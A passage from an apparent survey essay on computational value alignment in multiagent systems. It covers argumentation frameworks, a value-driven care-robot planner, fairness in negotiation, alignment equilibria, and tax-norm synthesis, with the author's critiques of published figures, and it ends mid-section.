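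The definition is demanding, because a single action that promotes both values is enough to show that they don't conflict inherently. Chhogyal and colleagues give pro-choice and pro-life as a natural example of inherently conflicting values. But free contraception would probably reduce abortions without restricting anyone's choice, so it seems to promote both, at least if "pro-life" means wanting fewer abortions. An agent that treated the two values as inherently conflicting would never look for such a policy.

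### Arguments that appeal to values

When no available action satisfies both values, the agent has to decide which reasons count for more. *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2002) represents a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. Each argument appeals to a value, and an audience is a ranking of those values. Argument A defeats argument B if A attacks B and the audience doesn't rank B's value above A's.

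With a given ranking, a program can work out which arguments to accept:

1. Accept every argument that no other argument defeats.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted one defeats.
3. Repeat both steps with the arguments that remain.

This gives exactly one answer unless some arguments that share a value attack each other in a circle.

Bench-Capon's main example is a case from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He runs to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic, finds nobody home, and takes some of her insulin. The question is whether he owes her compensation.

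| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| a: Hal may use other people's property to save his life | life | d |
| b: anyone who infringes property rights must pay compensation | property | a |
| c: nobody should die because he is too poor to pay | life | b |
| d: even starvation is no defence against theft | property | c |

An audience that ranks life first accepts a, because b's attack on a fails. Argument a then defeats d, which leaves c undefeated, and c defeats b. This audience therefore concludes that Hal owes nothing if he can't pay. For an audience that ranks property first, c's attack on b fails, so it accepts b and d, rejects a and c, and concludes that Hal must pay.

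But a new argument, e, is that taking the insulin also puts Carla in danger. It appeals to life and attacks a. Argument b attacks e, because replacing the insulin would remove the danger. Another argument, f, is that nobody may save his own life by endangering someone else's. It also appeals to life. It attacks c, and argument a attacks it. Now both audiences accept b. For those who put life first, e defeats a, so f survives and defeats c, and nothing is left to defeat b.

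Bench-Capon calls an argument like b objectively acceptable because it is acceptable however the audience ranks the values. If Carla were a pharmacist who didn't need the insulin, e would no longer apply and the outcome would again depend on the ranking.

This is useful for an agent with two value systems, because it can treat its user and the community as two audiences. If both accept the same argument, the agent can act on it without deciding whose ranking matters more. If they don't, the agent may still benefit from looking for further facts before it takes sides, as in the example of Carla's diabetes.

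The method ignores how much of a value is at stake. An argument about saving a life and one about a tiny reduction in risk are both labelled "life", and either would defeat any argument from property. Someone also has to write down the arguments and assign a value to each. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, assume that all participants agree on the arguments and their values, but admit that this isn't true in many disputes.

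An agent doesn't need a full ranking of the values. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) defines an audience as a partial ordering, which can leave some pairs of values unranked. Attacks between unranked values succeed. Checking whether an argument is acceptable is quick for one ranking, but checking whether any ranking would make it acceptable can be very slow, since ten values alone have 3,628,800 strict rankings. Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, report that this second problem is NP-hard even for quite restricted frameworks, so no known method is fast in every case. Complexity was the most common limitation in the 57 articles they reviewed.

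In *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney work with belief-desire-intention agents, which have explicit beliefs about the world, goals, and plans they have committed to. They add functions that connect these to values, so that an agent can argue for and against possible actions. Morgan and Wyner describe a related example in which a farmer has to take seeds, a chicken and a dog across a river. He judges each crossing by the values it promotes or demotes, such as making progress and keeping the animals happy. They point out that choosing the best action at each step can lead to a worse result than judging a whole sequence of actions.

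### Choosing a plan by its effects on values

The agent in *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) judges whole sequences of actions. It is a simplified care robot that has to provide an elderly person's meal. It uses a goal-plan tree, in which each goal branches into the plans that could achieve it and each plan branches into sub-goals. To serve a meal, for instance, the robot has to choose the food, prepare it and have the user eat it.

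Programmers label each plan with its effects on four values. The totals are shown below. The local pizzeria's figures are averages over good weather, when someone can walk there, and bad weather.

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Pizza from the local pizzeria | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
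| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |

The first step, choosing the food, affects only desire, so an agent that considered only this step would always choose pizza. The losses in health and wealth come later, when someone fetches the pizza and the user eats it.

Each value v has a target T(v), a current state S(v) and a salience, which is how much the value matters for the goal at hand. A standard optimisation program looks for the plan that minimises

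Σ salience(v) · (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²,

where S(v) is the state after the plan. Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones, and a value above its target adds nothing. The states also decay over time if the agent does nothing for them.

Priorities therefore shift without anyone changing the salience. After a week of pizza, the desire for it is well satisfied and health is far below target, so the next meal will probably be healthier. The same mechanism would also handle the case of Tzeng and Dignum's cyclist, who drives to work on one dreadful day. The drive increases the shortfall for the environment, which makes the bicycle more attractive on the following days, but the system doesn't have to treat the drive as a failure.

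The test covered only this scenario and involved no users. The program took about a quarter of a second to find a plan. It picks the frozen meal when all four values are equally important at the moment of choosing, and toast when wealth overrides everything else.

Another published result doesn't follow from the formula. Cranefield and colleagues report that local pizza is best when all targets are 100, salience is equal, and the states are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. But the formula gives local pizza a total of 9,521 and the frozen meal 6,554, and a lower total is better. The four states may be in the wrong order, since local pizza is best with desire at 20, health at 80, wealth at 110 and sustainability at 50.

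A more serious limitation is the design rule that conflicting values can't both be important at the same time. This keeps the calculations well behaved, but the choices people most want help with are often those where both values matter a great deal.

### Weights or a strict ranking?

Bench-Capon's audiences rank values strictly, while Cranefield's robot trades them off. The difference matters even when both put the same value first. If the robot's user values wealth most, other values could still together outweigh it in a trade-off, which a strict ranking would not allow.

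With a strict ranking, the robot compares the meals on wealth first and uses the other values only to break a tie. Toast costs 1 and the frozen meal costs 7, so it serves toast. If the robot instead weights wealth at 0.4 and each of the other three values at 0.2, the frozen meal scores 2 + 2 − 2.8 + 3 = 4.2, toast scores 1 − 2 − 0.4 + 4 = 2.6, and both pizzas score below zero. The robot therefore serves the frozen meal, whose advantage of 20 in health outweighs its extra cost of 6.

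Most people would probably prefer the second result. Under a strict ranking, lower values only break ties, and exact ties are rare when effects are numbers, so the lower values hardly ever affect the decision. With weights, however, a large enough gain in a lower value can override a higher one. A robot that gave privacy any finite weight would hand over its user's medical records if the discount on her groceries were large enough.

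Thresholds are a common compromise. If any meal that costs 10 or less counts as cheap enough, then toast, the frozen meal and the multinational's pizza tie on wealth. The robot can choose the healthiest of the three, which is the frozen meal. But the threshold rules out a meal costing 10.01, however healthy it is.

When there are only a few options, weighting the values can also give the same choice as ranking them strictly, provided the top value has a large enough weight. In this example, if the other values share the remaining weight equally, the agent chooses toast whenever the weight on wealth is above 0.53. Some designers use the same idea to set a learning agent's rewards so that ethical behaviour is always optimal.

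Morgan and Wyner report that rankings are more common than numerical weights in the systems they reviewed, all of which reason explicitly rather than through a language model. If people give only a ranking, as the doctors at the Hospital del Mar did, the designer must either apply it strictly or make up weights.

The same question arises when the user's values conflict with the collective's. Suppose the robot works in a care home. A resident gives desire a weight of 0.7 and the other three values 0.1 each, while the home gives health 0.7 and the others 0.1 each.

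| | Resident's score | Home's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Local pizza | 12.55 | −1.25 | 5.65 |
| Multinational's pizza | 12 | −3 | 4.5 |
| Toast | 4.4 | −4.6 | −0.1 |

If both value systems count equally, the resident gets the frozen meal. She gets her pizza only if her values carry at least 73 per cent of the weight. The home could instead set a limit, such as allowing no meal that lowers health by more than 5, and leave the rest to her. She would then get pizza from the local pizzeria. For meals, the limit seems better because it protects what the home cares about most without letting the home override her choice at every dinner. But no designer can foresee every situation, and Morgan and Wyner note that agents may need a way to depart from a norm when it doesn't fit.

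### Working out what the others value

An agent that deals with others can do better if it knows what they care about. A proposal in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) has agents build explicit models of one another from direct contact and hearsay. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to others. An agent predicts what another will do by running its own decision procedure with the other's presumed beliefs in place of its own. It could then recognise, for example, that punishing an agent that will always break a rule wastes effort.

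Osman, Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra applied this to values in a paper on what they call perspective-dependent value alignment. As Osman summarises it, an agent can analyse a norm from the standpoint of another agent's value system as well as its own. Montes (2023), in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, her doctoral thesis, provides the components:

1. A formal language describes an interaction, including its rules.
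2. A program turns the description into a game, a tree of the moves open to each participant.
3. Standard game theory gives a probability for each outcome.
4. The agent judges the outcomes by its own values.
5. It replaces its own values with those it believes another agent has, and judges them again.

A single parent's assistant in uHelp could use this to assess the limit on requests for help, and would predict the 85-year-old man's objection before anyone proposed the rule.

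The agent's decision depends on whether it has estimated the other's values correctly. *What Do You Care About* (2023) proposes inferring values from emotional expressions. If a neighbour gets angry when somebody reads her post, she presumably values privacy. The model identifies which values someone holds but not how she ranks them, which the paper leaves for later work. Nearly everyone values both life and property, so an agent would need to know how a person ranks the two to predict her verdict in the dispute over Hal's insulin.

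Mistakes about other people's values can also be harder to notice than mistakes about the user's. A user can correct her own profile, but the 85-year-old man may never find out that someone else's assistant has a profile of him.

### Negotiating with values

Agents that disagree can negotiate. In a typical automated negotiation, each agent has a utility function that scores every possible deal and a threshold for accepting one. The agents take turns making offers and lower their thresholds as the deadline approaches. Osman describes an approach she developed with Rodriguez Cimaa and de Jonge that adds social values such as fairness and equality to the agents' individual utilities, but she gives no results for it.

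Adding fairness to each agent's score can help agents agree. Suppose two assistants have to divide a list of errands between their users, and the possible deals are worth (9, 3), (6, 6) or (3, 9) to the first and second user. If both assistants were purely selfish, the first would start by proposing (9, 3) and the second (3, 9). Suppose instead that each assistant's score for a deal is half its own user's benefit plus half a fairness score, which is 10 minus the difference between the two users' benefits. The first assistant then rates the three deals at 6.5, 8 and 3.5, and the second rates them at 3.5, 8 and 6.5. Both prefer the even deal, so they agree at once. The result is the same for any weight on fairness above one third.

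This works less well when only one side is fair. If the first assistant opens with (6, 6), the second demands (3, 9) and they meet halfway, the first user gets 4.5. If the first assistant had opened with the selfish (9, 3), meeting halfway would have given its user 6. An agent that cares about fairness therefore needs a strategy for opponents that don't, such as refusing to concede below the even deal.

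The fairness score also counts only the benefits to the two users whose assistants are negotiating. The assistants could agree on an even split between their users by leaving all the unpleasant errands to a third volunteer, and the score would not reflect this. Osman and d'Inverno's condition for an even workload would detect the unfairness if applied to the whole community.

*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) argues that systems that adjust themselves while running still lack an explicit capability for ethics-based negotiation, and that most existing techniques deal with economic utilities or resource allocation. These techniques fit ethical preferences poorly, because such preferences depend on the person and the context and often have no clear point at which they are satisfied. In the errands example, someone had to decide that a difference of 6 in benefit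 takes 6 points off fairness, and the users might well disagree.

### Explaining a decision in terms of values

A useful explanation in terms of values has to cover how each option affects the relevant values, how much weight each value had, and what would have changed the decision. For the user who puts wealth first with a weight of 0.4, the robot could explain that the frozen meal costs 6 more than toast but is much better for her health, and that it would have served toast if wealth had a weight above about 0.5.

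Cranefield and colleagues see this as a main advantage of their approach. A few values can account for many unrelated decisions, so a user could learn to predict what the robot will do next. But they left the mechanism for producing explanations to future work. Eight years later, Osman and her group were still only planning to build explanations on their formal representation of values.

Explanations of this kind can easily sound good and be wrong, because almost every option promotes some value. Toast is sustainable, the frozen meal is healthy and pizza is what the user wants, so a program could justify any of them after the fact. One way to test an explanation is to remove each value in turn and see whether the choice changes. In the example where the formula favours the frozen meal over local pizza, the robot changes its choice, to toast, only if it ignores health, so "For the sake of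 your health" is the right explanation. Sustainability is further below its target than health (80 compared with 50), but the robot still chooses the frozen meal if it ignores sustainability.

We can't tell from the robot's single scenario whether such explanations leave people better off. A study could show people a few decisions with or without explanations and ask them to predict the next one. It should also include some bad decisions with plausible explanations, because an explanation that makes people accept a bad decision does harm. Morgan and Wyner name the lack of realistic scenarios and data as a weakness of the field, and suggest building common test cases so researchers can compare methods.

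Argumentation offers a different kind of explanation by tracing a disagreement to its source. If two people reach opposite verdicts on Hal, the framework shows whether they rank life and property differently or one of them didn't know that Carla was diabetic. Telling that person about her diabetes can settle the second disagreement, but no such fact can settle the first.

A group's decisions may have no such explanation. Lisowski and colleagues consider panels of experts who report which attacks between arguments they regard as successful, perhaps because they would rather not reveal their values. They prove that if the rule for combining these reports meets some natural requirements, there may be no ranking of values that justifies the result. Suppose we return to the three members whose rankings of speed, fairness and privacy formed a cycle under majority voting, and they now vote on three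 attacks. The argument from fairness attacks the argument from speed, privacy attacks fairness, and speed attacks privacy. A majority rejects each attack. No ranking can explain all three votes, because it would have to place speed above fairness, fairness above privacy, and privacy above speed.

One solution is to work out a ranking of values for each expert from the attacks between arguments that she accepts, and then combine the rankings. The group's decision then always has an explanation in terms of values. But several rankings can fit the same judgements, so the explanation may rest on a ranking that an expert doesn't hold.

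## Choosing rules that align the whole group

Every agent in a group can follow its own values perfectly, and the group can still end up in a state that its members would gladly leave. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, show this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Their payoffs are as follows, with agent A's first:

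| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| A defects | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each agent has one value. If it values personal gain, it scores a round at −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1 when it earns 0, 3, 6 or 9. If it values equality, it scores the round at

1 − 2 · |x_A − x_B| / (x_A + x_B),

where x_A and x_B are the agents' total earnings so far. An agent's alignment is its average score over ten rounds and 10,000 simulated games.

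### Equilibria of values

A set of strategies is an alignment equilibrium if no agent can raise its own alignment by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. For every agent i and every other strategy eᵢ that it could adopt,

Algnᵢ(e₁*, …, eᵢ*, …, eₙ*) ≥ Algnᵢ(e₁*, …, eᵢ, …, eₙ*).

An alignment equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium with alignment instead of payoffs and strategies for the whole game instead of single moves. If the agents play only one round and their scores are their payoffs, the two definitions are the same. Montes and Sierra leave open when an alignment equilibrium exists. Nash's theorem should cover the case where each agent has a finite number of strategies and can choose among them at random, because average alignment then behaves like an expected payoff.

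Like a Nash equilibrium, an alignment equilibrium can be bad for everyone. Suppose each agent cooperates with a fixed probability. If both value gain, both always defect and each has an alignment of −1/3, although each would have 1/3 if both always cooperated. Both also defect if A values gain and B values equality. A defects whatever B does, and B defects because that keeps their earnings equal. B's alignment is then at its maximum of 1, but each agent earns 3 a round instead of the 6 it would earn if both cooperated.

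Montes and Sierra report that when both agents value equality, there is an equilibrium wherever the two cooperate equally often. This is true if both always cooperate or both always defect, but not in general. If B cooperates 90 per cent of the time, A scores about 0.78 by doing the same and about 0.83 by always cooperating. When both agents occasionally defect, their moves differ more often than when only one does, and ten rounds are too few for the differences to cancel out. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so a shared commitment to equality doesn't guarantee that the pair will avoid it.

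In another experiment, A can react to B's last move. It can play tit-for-tat (copy B), mostly cooperate (defect only after both have defected) or mostly defect (cooperate only after both have cooperated). B still cooperates with a fixed probability. If A values equality and plays tit-for-tat, B does best by always cooperating, even if B cares only about gain. If A values gain, it mostly defects, and B then does best by defecting as well, even if B values equality. The outcome therefore depends on the values of the agent that can respond. (The paper also lists tit-for-tat against constant defection as an equilibrium for two agents that value gain. But B could raise its score from −0.27 to 0.27 by always cooperating.)

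A designer who has no control over the agents can still change the rules.

### Judging a norm by where it leads

In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) describe the world as a set of states and the actions that lead from one to another. They treat a value as a preference over states. For a given agent and value, Prf(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how much the agent prefers the new state s′ to the old state s. A norm changes which transitions occur. Under a 20 per cent income tax, for example, payday leads to a state in which the worker has only 80 per cent of her salary.

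The alignment of a norm with a value is the average preference over all the steps of all the paths that are possible under the norm:

Algn = (sum of Prf over every step of every path) / (total number of steps).

Two norms can be compared by subtracting one's alignment from the other's. There are usually too many paths to check, so a program samples paths of a fixed length. This score rates a norm by the states it leads to, whereas the alignment score of a value taxonomy rates behaviour that somebody has already described.

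Suppose the two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma start with 6 each, and a new norm fines every defection 5. Sierra and colleagues measure inequality as the difference between the two players' amounts divided by the larger amount. The preference for equality is the inequality before the round minus the inequality after it.

| Moves | Wealth without the fine | Preference | Wealth with the fine | Preference |
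|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 12, 12 | 0 | 12, 12 | 0 |
| Only A cooperates | 6, 15 | −0.6 | 6, 10 | −0.4 |
| Only B cooperates | 15, 6 | −0.6 | 10, 6 | −0.4 |
| Both defect | 9, 9 | 0 | 4, 4 | 0 |
| Average | | −0.3 | | −0.2 |

The fine improves alignment with equality by 0.1, but this average gives all four outcomes the same weight, as if the players chose their moves by tossing coins. Self-interested players would both defect without the fine. With it, they would both cooperate, because cooperating would earn 6 rather than 4 against a cooperator and 0 rather than −2 against a defector. Their wealth would be equal either way, so the fine would not make them more equal, though it would raise each player's earnings from 3 to 6.

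Sierra and colleagues assume for simplicity that all transitions are equally likely, though they acknowledge that real ones are not. They compare taxes on the game's payoffs using 20,000 random games of ten rounds. A flat tax takes a third of every payoff, and an incremental tax takes 3 from a payoff of 6 and 5 from a payoff of 9. For an agent that wants only equal wealth, the incremental tax is best whenever one player always makes the same move. The flat tax makes no difference because it leaves each player's share of the total wealth unchanged.

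However, the incremental tax cuts the payoff for mutual cooperation to 3, the same as for mutual defection, while an agent that defects against a cooperator still gets 4. Self-interested agents would keep defecting. The alignment score doesn't show this problem because the agents don't respond to payoffs.

The paper also tests other readings of equality, but one of its formulas rewards the behaviour it was meant to discourage. The formula is for an agent that wants more for itself only if equality doesn't suffer, but it subtracts the other agent's proportional gain from the agent's own. If both players start with 6, exploiting the other player scores 0.3 and mutual cooperation scores 0. The formula for reciprocity in the value taxonomy is also reversed.

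### Searching for the best taxes

A program can search for better norms instead of comparing a few that people have written. *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) introduced a method for this, and *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) developed it further. The designer describes the states of the system, writes norms with adjustable numbers, and gives a formula for each value. The program then looks for the numbers that produce the highest alignment.

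Their example is a society of 200 agents who start with random wealth between 0 and 100. In every round, the agents pay taxes into a common fund, which grows by 5 per cent before the authorities hand it back. Ten of the agents always try to evade their taxes, and the other 190 always pay. The authorities divide the population into fifths by wealth, and four norms govern the system:

- a tax rate on the wealth of each fifth;
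- the share of the fund that each fifth gets back;
- the probability of catching an evader, which can't exceed 50 per cent;
- the extra fine for an evader who gets caught, who can't lose more than everything she has.

The equality score is 1 − 2 · (Gini index of wealth after ten rounds). Fairness means that evaders should suffer for evading, and its score is 2 · (share of evaders in the poorest fifth) − 1. To promote both values, the program maximises the product of the two scores, with a correction so that two negative scores don't produce a positive one.

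The search uses a genetic algorithm:

1. The program creates 100 tax systems with random numbers.
2. It simulates each system 500 times and averages the scores of the final states.
3. It draws two systems at random and keeps the better one as a parent, finds a second parent in the same way, and blends their numbers to make new systems.
4. The new systems replace the old ones, except that the five best old systems take the place of the five worst new ones.
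5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until a system scores above 0.9, 50 generations pass without improvement, or it reaches 500 generations.

The table shows the systems it found. The last row comes from a separate search that maximised the lower of the two scores. The table lists rates and shares from the poorest fifth to the richest.

| Search target | Tax rates (%) | Shares of the fund (%) | Caught (%) | Fine (%) | Equality | Fairness |
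|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No active norms | 0 for all | 20 each | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44 | 61 | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45 | 56 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Product of both | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31 | 77 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Lower score | 4, 60, 74, 33, 58 | 3, 37, 35, 16, 9 | 45 | 85 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

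The norms for equality lower the Gini index from 0.33 to about 0.03, but most evaders become the richest people in the society. Under the norms for fairness, about 96 per cent of evaders end up in the poorest fifth. Montes and Sierra explain that undetected evaders rise into the upper groups, where high taxes reduce the wealth of everyone who gets caught or pays honestly, and that the fund then goes mainly to the middle groups, where most agents are honest. The poorest fifth gets almost nothing back, so evaders who fall into it stay there.

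But the poorest fifth has 40 agents, and the whole society has only ten evaders. At least 30 of those 40 agents have paid every tax they owed, and they share 2 per cent of the fund with the evaders. Montes and Sierra note that these norms impoverish many law-abiding citizens. Few people would call that fair, but the formula for fairness depends only on where the evaders fall in the distribution of wealth. A better formula might compare each evader with an honest agent who started with the same wealth.

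The "optimal" systems may not be the best possible, because the searches for equality and fairness were set to stop once a score passed 0.9. The scores of 0.95 and 0.93 show only that very good systems exist. Another run might find quite different tax rates with similar scores, so it is risky to read much into a particular rate.

### How much does each norm contribute?

To find out which norms matter, Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. They add the norms one at a time and measure how much each improves the alignment when it joins. A norm's contribution depends on which others are already there, so the Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. For norm i in a system N of n norms,

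φᵢ = Σ |N′|! · (n − |N′| − 1)! / n! · [Algn(N′ ∪ {i}) − Algn(N′)],

where the sum runs over all sets N′ of norms from N that leave out i.

Suppose catching evaders raises fairness by 0.2 on its own, fines do nothing unless the authorities catch somebody, and the two together raise fairness by 0.8. Catching contributes 0.2 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The fine contributes 0 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its value is 0.3, and the two values add up to the full 0.8.

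| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Product of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Shares of the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Improvement over no active norms | 0.61 | 1.52 | 0.88 |

Montes and Sierra prove that the Shapley values must add up to the improvement in the last row. In the last column, they add up to 0.83, but the improvement is 0.88. The difference is too large to be a rounding error, so one of the published figures is probably wrong.

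They conclude from the first column that equality comes almost entirely from collecting taxes, and that wealth evens out as soon as agents have paid. This is a misreading, because a flat tax doesn't change the Gini index and the rates in this system are fairly flat. If two people own 20 and 80 and each pays a quarter, they have 15 and 60, which is the same ratio. Inequality falls only when the 25 collected is split equally between them, which leaves them with 27.5 and 72.5.

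Redistribution scores only 0.03 because the method removes a norm by replacing its numbers with neutral ones, and the neutral setting for redistribution gives each fifth an equal share. The best system for equality already has nearly equal shares, so this replacement hardly changes anything. A Shapley value therefore measures the effect of changing a norm from its neutral setting. Testing whether redistribution matters at all would require a baseline in which nobody gets anything back.

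A Shapley value of zero can also be misleading. The tax rates have a value of 0.00 for both aims together, but they may raise alignment in some combinations of norms and lower it in others. A value of zero guarantees that a norm has no effect only if adding norms never lowers alignment, which was true only of the system for equality.

### Serving two values at once

Montes and Sierra call a set of values compatible to degree d under a system of norms if the system's alignment with each value is at least d. Equality and fairness are compatible only to degree −0.28 under the norms for equality, but to degree 0.60 under the norms for fairness. Compatibility therefore depends on both the values and the norms. A better set of norms raises alignment with both values to 0.74, so the low degree under the norms for equality doesn't mean that the two values can't coexist.

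The last row of the tax table comes from a search for the highest possible compatibility, which maximises the lower of the two scores, much as the egalitarian way of combining value systems minimises the largest distance from any member. Montes and Sierra admit that the result hardly improves on maximising the product, which already achieved 0.71. Maximising the lower score instead of the product raises equality by 0.03 but lowers fairness by 0.14, so the choice is again a value judgement.

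Searching with a single target requires making that judgement in advance. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) instead uses multi-objective evolutionary algorithms, which optimise several values at once, whether or not they are compatible. The method also allows different groups of agents to have different values, alongside values that the whole system shares.

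Algorithms of this kind typically return a set of solutions in which no solution beats another on one value without doing worse on a different one. The four tax systems that Montes and Sierra found are such a set, since each offers less equality or less fairness than the next. People could then look at what each system would mean for them before choosing, which seems more natural than agreeing beforehand to multiply the scores. With many values, however, the set can become very large, and most people would struggle to compare hundreds of tax systems.

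### Picking norms from a list

Sometimes the candidate norms already exist, and a decision-maker only has to choose among them. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) presents a way to do this without numerical input. The decision-maker ranks the values and states which norms promote each value, which exclude each other, which can replace each other, and which are more general versions of others.

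In an example set at an airport border, one norm promotes free movement by letting everybody cross freely. The others promote safety by requiring an identity card, a passport, a security check or a customs form. The free-crossing norm cannot be combined with any of the others, while the identity card and passport requirements can replace each other.

The method uses the ranking of values to rank individual norms, and then to rank all combinations of norms. Combinations that contain a more preferred norm rank higher. Among otherwise equal combinations, the larger one ranks higher, because the method assumes that every candidate norm is beneficial. The method selects the highest-ranked combination without conflicts or redundancy. Serramia and colleagues prove that a linear program finds this combination.

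Ranking the values avoids a bias in the researchers' own earlier method, which gave each value a number. Suppose free movement counts for 3 and safety for 2, and a program picks the set of norms with the most points. Open borders get 3 points, but three safety checks get 6, so the lower-ranked value wins because more norms promote it. With the newer method, free movement wins if it is ranked first. But even a slight preference for free movement is then enough to remove every safety check, as can happen with any strict ranking.

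The method has no simulation, so it doesn't depend on assumptions about how travellers behave, but somebody has to know beforehand what each norm promotes. Montes and Sierra object that what a norm promotes has to be checked by looking at outcomes. If the security checks caused a dangerous crush in the arrivals hall, the list would still record that they promote safety. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* points out that researchers often use functions that link norms to values but seldom formalise those functions.

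A sensible way to combine the two approaches would be to use the list to narrow down the candidates, then a simulation to check those that remain for side effects.

### Policies that discriminate against the poor

Researchers have also applied simulation to social policy. The philosopher Adela Cortina coined the word "aporophobia" for fear and rejection of the poor. In *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?*, Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024) studied whether policies that reflect this attitude increase inequality. As Osman describes the study, experts classified policies as aporophobic or not, and the aporophobic ones led to greater inequality in an agent-based simulation.

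Here people decide what counts as discrimination, and the simulation only computes the consequences. This is a better division of labour than in the tax game, where no one had to approve the norms the program found. Experts might well have classified the tax game's fairness norms as aporophobic, since they withhold almost the entire fund from the poorest fifth to punish ten evaders.

The finding is plausible, and it gives policymakers a reason to look at discrimination as a cause of inequality as well as a wrong in itself. But it comes from a simulation, so how far it applies to a real city depends on whether the simulated people respond to policies as the city's residents would. The strongest test would be to compare the simulation with what happened after a real policy change.

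### Agents that break or exploit the rules

The same doubt applies to all the simulations in this field. In the tax game, 190 agents pay whatever the norms require because Montes and Sierra programmed them to. The method itself doesn't require this assumption, and Montes and Sierra expect that the best norms would change if agents could decide for themselves.

Their own results suggest that the change could be large. An evader who escapes detection pays nothing, and one who is caught loses at most all their wealth. If the authorities catch 45 per cent of evaders, evasion therefore costs at most 45 per cent of an agent's wealth on average. Under the norms for fairness, the two richest fifths pay 72 and 66 per cent, so they would lose less by evading. Under the norms for the product of both values, the authorities catch only 31 per cent of evaders, and evasion is cheaper on average for all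 160 agents outside the poorest fifth.

Agents can also exploit norms without breaking them. Suppose the line between the third and fourth fifths falls at a wealth of 60. Under the norms for fairness, an agent with 61 pays 72 per cent and keeps about 17, while an agent with 59 pays 37 per cent and keeps about 37. An agent just above the line would therefore gain by giving 2 to another agent before tax is collected, and would also get a larger share of the fund as a member of the third fifth.

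One response is to make violations impossible, which researchers call regimentation. The uHelp app can refuse to post an eleventh request, so nobody has to detect or punish the violation. Software platforms can do this far more often than governments. But it only works for actions that pass through the software, and it doesn't stop a member who follows the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose.

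Another option is to punish violations. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a fine of 5, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 9 minus the expected fine, compared with 6 for cooperating. The fine therefore deters defection only if the authorities catch more than 60 per cent of defections. The same threshold applies when the other player defects. If the authorities catch only half, defecting still earns more, and the players end up both defecting and paying fines. A designer has to choose the size of the fine and the effort spent on detection together, and should include the cost of detection in the search, which the tax game treats as zero.

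Norms that agents have reason to follow need less policing. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017) describes a program that recognises when agents need to coordinate, learns how well different norms work for them, and lets successful norms spread. The program aims for a system of norms that all the agents adopt and in which no alternative norm would serve them better. This addresses compliance, but the program measures success by the agents' own payoffs, and a stable norm isn't necessarily a good one. For example, constant defection is stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma when there is no fine for defecting.

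It would make sense to combine stability with alignment by letting the agents adapt to each candidate set of norms and scoring the state in which they settle. Montes and Sierra had proposed something close to this, a study of how taxes, fines and bans shift alignment equilibria. The drawback is the amount of computation, since a full search in the tax game already requires up to 25 million simulated games (100 systems × 500 runs × 500 generations), and the agents would have to learn afresh for every system.

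Agents may also be more willing to follow norms they have agreed on themselves. Sierra and colleagues also ask which group of agents best fits a given set of norms. A community like uHelp would benefit more from learning which members a rule works badly for and asking them about it before the vote.

Two papers published in 2025 tested parts of both replies. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* adds sanctions to a programming language for norms and applies the extended language to a laboratory plant. *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-governing Voluntary Organisations* uses simulations to compare groups that deliberate with groups that govern themselves by explicit rules, looking at how well each approach scales and how easily the rules can change. Engineers need such tools to build self-governing systems, but a test of the tax norms would have to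 let the taxpayers decide whether to pay.

A designer using a simulation has to guess in advance who will take part. Montes and Sierra call their method off-line for this reason, and contrast it with on-line methods, in which a program monitors the running system and changes the norms when it detects conflicts. Such a program would observe real tax evasion instead of relying on assumptions about it. But it would have to monitor more than open conflict, because most people could quietly stop paying their taxes without causing any conflict it might detect.

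## What happens when values change

Designers often decide at the start of a project which values matter and what they mean, and then treat both as settled. In *Design for value change*, Ibo van de Poel (2018) pointed out that this approach overlooks that values can change while people adopt and use a technology. If a uHelp community keeps its app for ten years, the rules that suited its founders may not suit its members by then.

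### Five kinds of change

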